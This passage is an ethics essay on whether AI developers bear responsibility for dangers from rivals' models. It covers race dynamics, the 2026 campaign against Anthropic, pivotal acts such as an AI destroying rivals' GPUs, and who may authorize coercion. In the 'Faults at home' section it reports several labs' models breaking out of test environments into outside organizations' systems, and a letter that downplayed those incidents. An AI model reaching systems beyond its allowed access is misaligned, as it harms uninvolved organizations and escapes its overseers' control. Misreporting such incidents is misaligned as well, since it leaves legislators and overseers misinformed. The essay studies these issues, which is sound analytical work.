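A bad outcome can arise even when everyone involved seems to behave acceptably. Kugelberg and Stemplowska retell a story by the philosopher Iris Marion Young about Sandy, a single mother whose building is sold to a developer. She finds a flat far from her job and buys a car for the commute, but then can't afford the three-month deposit. The landlords and the developer follow ordinary practices, and people even try to help her, yet she may become homeless.

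Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, proposes a social connection model for such cases. People who contribute through their ordinary activities to a process with unjust results share responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame. This is a political responsibility, which they meet by organizing with others. Young thinks four considerations help to determine what each person should do:

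- **Power.** People with more influence over the process should do more to change it. A frontier developer can influence rivals' standards, while a hospital cannot.
- **Privilege.** People who benefit from the process can usually afford to change it. The successful developers have gained money and status from the race.
- **Interest.** People who would gain from a change have a reason to work for it. This includes the victims, so hospitals share the responsibility too.
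- **Collective ability.** People who already belong to an organized group can act together more easily. Developers have an industry body, and more than a thousand of their employees have signed a joint letter.

This approach suits AI well, because a race can be dangerous even if each company has understandable reasons for keeping up. But it makes it hard to tell who isn't connected to the race, since chip designers, investors and everyone who uses a chatbot help to sustain it. For this reason, *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) sets out to clarify what "connection" means. It is also hard to tell when a company has done enough. A developer that attended a few meetings might claim to have met its responsibility, and its critics would have no agreed measure for disputing the claim.

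In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, Wood (2012) argues that a company may have to use its leverage over others even when it hasn't contributed to the harm. But he doesn't think leverage alone is enough to create this responsibility. He thinks it would be absurd if a prosperous Canadian company with no ties to Cambodia had to improve the lives of Cambodian children simply because it could.

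Wood therefore sets four conditions:

1. The company has a morally significant connection to the victims or to whoever is harming them.
2. It can make a difference.
3. It can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
4. The threat to human rights is serious.

The danger to the hospitals clearly meets the last condition. Whether A can make a difference at an acceptable cost depends on what it tries. The first condition is the hardest, since A and B may have no dealings. However, Wood accepts two kinds of connection, either of which can be enough. One is a relationship with the people involved, and he says a company can have such a relationship with its competitors. The other is a link between the threatened interest and the company's own activities.

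One of Wood's examples suggests how far the second kind might reach. A Norwegian oil company in Nigeria has no duty to protest against a death sentence in a state where it doesn't operate, if the case has nothing to do with the company or the oil industry. This implies that a case about the company's industry might be different. If so, A's expertise in hacking models could connect it to attacks with B's model, although under the UN Guiding Principles it normally wouldn't.

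This extends Wood's argument in a way he might not accept. If sharing an industry were always enough to connect a company to misuse, every small AI company would be connected to every misuse of AI. Wood can limit this implication because he treats responsibility as a matter of degree. A small company with a weak connection and no influence over B would owe very little, while a leading developer whose safety practices B often copies would owe more.

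### Did the developer help to create the danger?

So far A has been a bystander to B's carelessness. If A's own conduct helped to make B's model dangerous, it may owe the hospitals something stricter than help:

1. Anyone who wrongly adds to a danger must repair what they added.
2. A developer sped up its rivals or led them to take less care.
3. Its rivals' models became more dangerous as a result.
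4. If the developer acted wrongly in doing so, it must help to repair the damage or reduce the danger.

Stemplowska separates cases where people created the problem from the debate about fair shares. Those cases concern corrective justice, so someone who pushed a person into a lake may not stop after doing a fair share of the rescue.

Suppose A published a training method in the spring, although it could foresee the danger, and B used the method to release its hacking model in June instead of September. The hospitals then had three fewer months to repair their software. A should do what it can to make up for the lost time, perhaps by paying for extra engineers. But it doesn't follow that A is responsible for all the harm B's model does after September, since B would have had the model by then anyway.

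In a real case, a critic has to show that rivals moved faster or took less care than they otherwise would have, and that the developer's conduct was a cause. Cheaper chips or another company's product might explain the change instead. The critic also has to show that the extra speed increased the danger, since defenders can benefit from better models too, and that the developer could have foreseen the effect.

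Amodei's admission that a leading company accelerates the field is useful evidence because it counts against his own company, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic sped up any particular rival or whether it acted wrongly. Tegmark's charge that the companies created the race still needs proof. Better evidence would be an internal message showing that company B moved up a release because of company A's latest model, or a method in B's model that clearly came from A's research. If B secretly trained its model on answers from A's despite A's efforts to prevent it, A contributed to the result but did little wrong. Wood thinks responsibility should reflect both how much a company contributed and how culpable it was.

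A developer may reply that another company would have set the same pace. Finley considers a similar excuse in a case where six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save two easily but no more than three. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones do nothing. Smith says that if he alone had helped, he and the first swimmer would have saved three each, so he didn't add to her work. Jones can say the same. Finley answers with Alvin Goldman's account of voting, in which everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote was decisive. By this reasoning, two developers that push the pace both contribute to the race, even if either alone would have been enough to start it. But the account doesn't determine how much repair each developer owes.

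The argument applies less to companies that join late. A developer founded this year didn't start the race, so it has no duty to repair what others did before it existed, but it is responsible for what it adds. A newcomer far behind the frontier might not affect anyone's schedule, but one that offers nearly the same abilities at a tenth of the price could make the leaders hurry. A company's duties to govern its own models and to help people in dire need don't depend on when it arrived.

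The companies with the greatest duty to repair may therefore not be the most careless ones today. An early leader with excellent safeguards could still owe something for having sped up its rivals, while a reckless newcomer might have very little to repair until its own model does harm.

### What a company cannot do

A developer could answer all these arguments by saying that it doesn't control its rivals. The principle that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, known as "ought implies can", partly supports this answer. A developer can't make a rival's model safe, so it has no duty to do so.

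But A can still try. Wood distinguishes a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make an effort, and a duty to make an effort requires only what a company is able to do. If the two remaining bystanders can each save four people before they are exhausted, neither has a duty to save five, but neither may stop after two just because they can't save everyone.

Finley applies the principle to rescuers with different abilities. Suppose three children are drowning. One swimmer could easily save two but does nothing. A weaker swimmer saves two with great effort, and the third child dies. Finley concludes that only the first swimmer has wronged the third child. Similarly, if A does everything it reasonably can and B's model still causes a disaster, A hasn't failed in its duty to help.

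A company might exploit this by making efforts that it knows will fail. Stemplowska answers that people under a duty must take reasonable steps to succeed. If B has ignored ten letters about its safeguards, an eleventh hardly counts as trying, and A should look for something more promising, such as helping the hospitals directly. A company may also be powerless now because of an earlier choice. Once A has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, but it may still be to blame for publishing them.

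The sacrifice required, the chance of success and the risk of making matters worse all limit the duty to try. If an effort has a probability *p* of doing an amount of good *g* and a probability *q* of doing an amount of harm *h*, its expected benefit is *pg* − *qh*. If this is negative, A should do something else. Even if it is positive, A has to ask whether the sacrifice is reasonable.

For instance, A could privately warn hospitals about a weakness in their software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this spares 200 patients from harm, and a 1% chance that the warning leaks and attackers harm 300. The expected net benefit is 20 − 3 = 17 patients spared. If the warning takes A's engineers two weeks, A should probably send it. If A instead published the weakness before the hospitals had fixed it, the chance of attackers harming 300 patients might rise to 10%. The expected net benefit would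 be 20 − 30 = −10, so A should keep the warning private.

A small chance of success doesn't always release a company. One chance in a thousand of sparing 100,000 people spares 100 people on average, which could justify a substantial effort. The views differ mainly over how much A must give up for that chance. Singer's strong principle might require a large part of A's profits, while Wood would ask only for what A can do without an unacceptable sacrifice. These probabilities are mostly guesses, and a company has a motive to guess low when the effort is expensive. Its estimate would be more convincing if it published its reasoning or let outsiders estimate the chance instead.

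### How the arguments match the grades of duty

| Argument | Highest grade of duty it clearly supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Govern one's own systems | Only as law, ethical custom and the owners' wishes require |
| Heath | Do not make others' conduct worse | No general duty to help |
| Murphy | A share of making others safer | The share doesn't grow when others default |
| David Miller | A share | Anything more is a humanitarian obligation that nobody may enforce |
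| Horton | A share that can grow | Unfairness counts for more as the extra cost rises |
| Stemplowska, Karnein and Finley | A share that grows when others default | The burden must be reasonable; Stemplowska's defence covers only dire need |
| Singer | A share that can grow very large | Stops only when the sacrifice becomes too great |
| Young | A share of a collective effort | No fixed amount, and no blame for the original problem |
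| Wood | A share, through influence over others | All four of his conditions must hold |
| The contribution argument | Do not make others' conduct worse, and repair the damage if one has | Only what the developer wrongly added |

The table's placement of several of these theories assumes that protecting people from a rival's AI is a form of rescue or reform, because the theories were not about rivals' products. Murphy, for example, wrote about helping people in general, and he could deny that companies are among those who owe this particular help.

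If the highest grade, answering for the outcome across the industry, means guaranteeing that nobody's AI does harm, none of the arguments supports it. Singer comes closest, because he would require A to keep going for as long as it could do more good at a tolerable sacrifice. This is much the same as a weaker version of the highest grade, which requires only that A persist and change course when its efforts fail. Murphy would let A stop much sooner, but only after it had done its fair share. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how large it thinks its share is.

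## Can a duty to the whole industry justify racing, or acting against rivals?

Critics usually object that a duty to the whole industry asks too much of a company. It may also permit too much, because a developer that feels responsible for everyone's AI can use that responsibility to justify building the most powerful systems itself, neglecting its own faults, or even stopping its rivals by force.

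### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what the builders and their governments choose to do. His case for having a company like Anthropic at the frontier runs roughly as follows:

1. Several companies and states can build powerful AI, and some will do so whether or not a careful developer joins them.
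2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how they train, test and release it.
3. So the world is safer if careful developers are among the leaders.
4. Leaders also have the most influence over rivals' practices.
5. So a careful developer should stay at the frontier.

The second premise is plausible for misuse, since filters and customer checks make a difference. It is less certain for systems much more capable than people. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi observes that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks its methods can solve the problem, but that anyone who thinks the problem is well beyond those methods will expect every company to do badly. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, a careful leader will fail too, perhaps sooner than a slower industry would have.

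The usual objection to the first premise is that powerful AI may be "coming anyway" partly because so many people have acted on that belief. Each new company at the frontier brings investment and gives the others another competitor to beat. Anyone who believes they are more careful than the rest can also make the same argument. OpenAI's Charter already stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have enough influence. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first more clearly. Both companies wanted to make AI safe, and they are now competing to build it.

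The first and fourth premises are also in tension. If rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic, they can't be paying much attention to what it does. But if they pay close attention, its new models probably speed them up. A defender can answer that rivals copy a company's safety practices without matching its speed, but they have at least as much reason to match a better product as a better policy.

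Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces, includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But if Amodei is right that a company can influence its rivals without leading, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. The desire for influence would then be a better reason to stay near the frontier than to win.

### The statement against Anthropic

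The objection became a public campaign on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for pursuing recursive self-improvement, and its co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organized the statement.

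The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The institute also quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but those words do not appear in the published text.

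At least 80 people had signed the petition when The National covered its launch in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several moral philosophers. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed.

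Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out the evidence for the charge that Anthropic is racing. In 2023 Anthropic warned publicly that using AI in AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks. That year, a leaked presentation showed that it was telling investors about an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". Its stock market filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

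This is good evidence that Anthropic is pursuing automated research and expects to profit from it, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic has sped up anyone else. If the argument for being at the frontier is sound, it isn't necessarily hypocritical to warn of a danger and work on it. People who reject that argument find the combination absurd. In June, David Sacks told the company, "you want the government to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

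Aguirre thinks Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. He therefore accepts something like a duty to the whole industry, but thinks it requires Anthropic to stop first.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. At the stock market launch the next day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. He also compared recent progress to a car that could suddenly go at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. That would still be 50% faster than before. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that "we would stop" if he and his colleagues came to believe they could not build AI safely.

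*The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for open-weight models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign. Some signatories want AI development to go faster. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for rapid technological growth, worries mainly that Anthropic will use regulation to hold others back. So the signatures are strong evidence that people from opposing camps distrust Anthropic, but they give little reason to think those people agree on what it should do instead.

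It may also be unfair to single out Anthropic, since the signatories admit that its rivals are racing too. They single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company, which is a reasonable complaint about its advertising. But if companies that warn of danger attract more criticism than those that don't, other companies may learn to keep quiet. In September, the institute's policy director had called for pressure on all AI companies in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026).

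Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, says that many safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. Outsiders can't check this. If he is right, Anthropic's success also gives it influence over the people who are supposed to hold it to account, a drawback missing from the argument for leading.

### What would show that a company lowers the total risk?

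Amodei's claim that Anthropic reduces the overall risk is hard to check because nobody can observe a world without the company, but we can say what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

Suppose each extra year before AI can build its own successors cuts the eventual chance of catastrophe by a tenth, because people use the time for research and legislation. If a company's presence brings that moment forward by a year, a risk that would have been 18% becomes 20%. To leave the world safer, the company must cut the risk by more than a tenth, to below 18%, through its own care and its influence on others. If its presence brings the moment forward by two years, a risk that would have been 16.2% becomes 20%, and the company must cut it by more than 19%. In general, if each year of preparation multiplies the risk by *k*, and the company takes away *t* years, its care and influence must multiply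 the risk by less than *k<sup>t</sup>*.

The figures are invented, but three things in the sum can be checked against evidence. One is how much the company speeds up its rivals. Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of this. If competitors also delay their next models, Anthropic was probably helping to speed them up. If competitors keep to their schedules, that supports the claim that AI is coming anyway, though it also means they didn't follow Anthropic's example.

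To show how careful a company is, independent evaluators would have to test several developers in the same way and publish the comparison, including how often each company's models do something dangerous without permission. METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality rules limit what they can compare.

The third is whether rivals become safer because of the company's example, which requires them to copy it even at a sacrifice, as described in the discussion of the race to the top. Calvin and Amodei each list evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating research. Amodei's includes strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists help in judging the company's motives, but neither measures its effect on the total.

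A company could make the claim easier to test by saying in advance what would refute it. Amodei's promise to stop would mean more if he said which test result, or how much acceleration among rivals, would change his mind.

### Faults at home

While developers were debating how to pace the industry, their own models were breaking into other people's computers. The table is based on the dated list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

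| Developer | Outside systems its models reached | Date in the list, 2026 | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 21 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier |
| Anthropic | Three organizations it did not name | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | One other company | 5 August | Meta blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm |
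| Google | Three companies, in May | 18 September | Google disclosed the breaches after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal |

In late September, AI agents also tried to get into a Canadian government website. Transluce saw similarities with OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them.

One response is that a developer should first govern what it builds. The companies' own systems harmed people who had never agreed to take part in a test, so the stricter duty not to harm applies. Each company also had more control over its own tests than it has over a rival. A developer that doesn't notice its model leaving a test environment is also poorly placed to supervise other developers' models.

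Rare failures matter here because developers run so many tests. If Anthropic's three breaches involved one run each, about one run in 47,000 led to a breach. At that rate, a company would expect about 21 breaches in a million runs. A safeguard that seems reliable in a few hundred trials may therefore be far too weak.

Work on the wider industry can also distort how a company describes its own failures. According to thezvi, Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Legislators who rely on a developer's advice about the industry need it to describe its own models accurately.

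The reply is that four companies with different managers had similar failures, which suggests a common problem. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has made a similar point about the dangers of self-improving AI. He thinks a good outcome probably requires the "whole industry" to leave its default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Companies that have the same problem can sometimes solve it separately. For example, a developer can check whether its test machines are connected to the internet, whatever its rivals do. Companies need to cooperate when the problem has a shared cause. A faulty set-up at an outside testing firm could affect several of its clients, and pressure to release models quickly affects every competitor.

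Cooperation also helps developers find failures, because a warning from one company can give others a reason to search their records. Anthropic announced its breaches nine days after OpenAI announced its own, though the dates don't prove that one disclosure prompted the other. Google's breaches stayed out of public view for about four months, which is a good argument for a reporting rule that covers every developer.

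Putting one's own systems first is more sensibly read as giving them priority when the two duties conflict than as finishing that work before helping anyone else, since the work never ends. If Company A needs its ten best security engineers to contain its next model, it shouldn't send three of them to advise Company B. If seven are enough, the other three are free to help. If A can't contain the model even with all ten, it should delay the model, even if staying at the frontier might help it influence B.

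### Pivotal acts

A developer might conclude that influence will never be enough, because a single careless rival could still cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), followed this thought to its end. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues roughly as follows:

1. Once one group can build AI powerful enough to destroy the world, others will soon be able to do so too.
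2. At least one of them will probably build it unsafely.
3. So the first group with powerful AI that it can control must use it to prevent the others from building unsafe AI.

Yudkowsky calls such a step a pivotal act. It has to change the situation decisively, so publishing a good safety method wouldn't count if some developers could ignore it. His example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train their models. He meant it to show how much power a pivotal act would require, and said he wouldn't recommend it. He also doubted that anyone knew how to make an AI safe enough for the task.

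In the earlier example, five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If nothing changes for 20 years, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. An act that ended the danger for good might therefore seem worthwhile even if it had a 10% chance of going disastrously wrong.

This calculation assumes that nobody else does anything for 20 years and that the plan has no effect until someone carries it out. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, disputed the second assumption in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). A lab that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them, and their governments, a reason to treat it as an enemy. They may race it, spy on it or try to sabotage it. Its own staff have less reason to trust one another, since whoever controls the system will be able to impose their will on everyone else.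 Rivals will also be reluctant to cooperate with it on safety.

The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can represent part of this worry. If B expects A to destroy B's business after winning, B has more to lose from A's victory, so enmity between the teams rises. A must then take less care to keep its lead, so its plan to end the race would make the race more dangerous long before A could carry it out.

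Critch accepts that the world may need a decisive change, but he doesn't think one group has to bring it about alone. For instance, a developer could show governments what its AI can do, and they could then regulate the chips. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether governments and other institutions would respond in time. If they wouldn't, Critch's alternative fails, but the forceful plan might fail too.

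According to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, MIRI now proposes an international agreement under which the United States and China would gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use. The agreement would still involve coercion, but by governments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a plan for a pivotal act, and Amodei says his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster" than others can build unsafe AI.

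### Who would have authorized it?

A company might acquire the power to stop its rivals without planning to. The leading American developers are only a few months apart, but Ajeya Cotra points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this gap would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If research moved ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at today's pace. The police and the army might then depend on one company's AI to protect them from that AI. Cotra concludes that private companies should not have the power of nation states.

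Anthropic's structure illustrates the problem of authority. An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). These arrangements determine who may decide for Anthropic, but they include nobody who represents OpenAI's users or the citizens of China. The board therefore could not authorize action against either group, even unanimously and with good intentions.

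A defender of a pivotal act could appeal to the right to protect others. A passer-by may knock a gun out of an attacker's hand without asking a court first. If B were about to release a model that would certainly kill millions of people, many would forgive A for disabling it. But that excuse holds only if the danger is immediate and clear and A has no milder way to stop it. A pivotal act would reach much further, because it would have to stop every unsafe project, including those that nobody has started yet. A company that carried one out would in effect govern other people indefinitely on its own judgment, and it would profit from having no rivals.

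Altman described the same danger in his April principles. He contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power more widely, and preferred the second. Hendrycks warned in November about a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company could reach that conclusion gradually and sincerely, since each argument for staying ahead also makes its own power look safer than anyone else's.

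Cotra is interested in two legal remedies. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no developer could keep the most powerful AI to itself. The second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to check that companies complied with both. The first remedy has a serious drawback, because it would forbid the kind of restricted access that Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview. A government would have to decide whether a dangerous model is a greater threat when it is widely available or when only one company has it.

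Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to both sides, replies that Anthropic's critics also want power over AI, since they would use governments to impose limits that others have not accepted. This is a fair warning about bad laws. But campaigners for a law still have to persuade legislators, and courts can strike the law down or voters can have it repealed. People whose chips a company had destroyed would have no such recourse.

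### Whose consent?

The further a form of influence restricts what other people can choose, the more it needs permission from someone outside the company.

| Form of influence | Whose consent it needs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | That of anyone whose confidential information it contains | The developer must not expose people to attack |
| Persuading | Nobody's, because the rival may refuse | The developer must be honest about its evidence and interests |
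| Lobbying | Nobody's to ask, but lawmakers must decide | The developer should say openly what it wants |
| Withholding its own models or services | That of its own directors | It must honour its contracts, and a joint refusal with rivals may break competition law |
| Coercing | That of a public authority with power over the target | Only an immediate and obvious danger could excuse acting without it |

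For a rival abroad, that authority would have to be the rival's own government or an international agreement that its government had joined. Permission from the US government would not give Anthropic the right to disable computers in Beijing, and the Chinese government might treat the attempt as an attack by the United States.

Withholding a resource can become coercion when the other side has no alternative. Dellinger notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents its Colossus data centre to Anthropic for training Claude. SpaceX may decide not to renew the lease, but if it threatened to cut off the machines in the middle of a training run unless Anthropic abandoned a line of research, it would be using a contract to govern a competitor. A safety condition would be much easier to defend if Anthropic had agreed to it when signing the lease and an independent body decided whether Anthropic had broken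 it.
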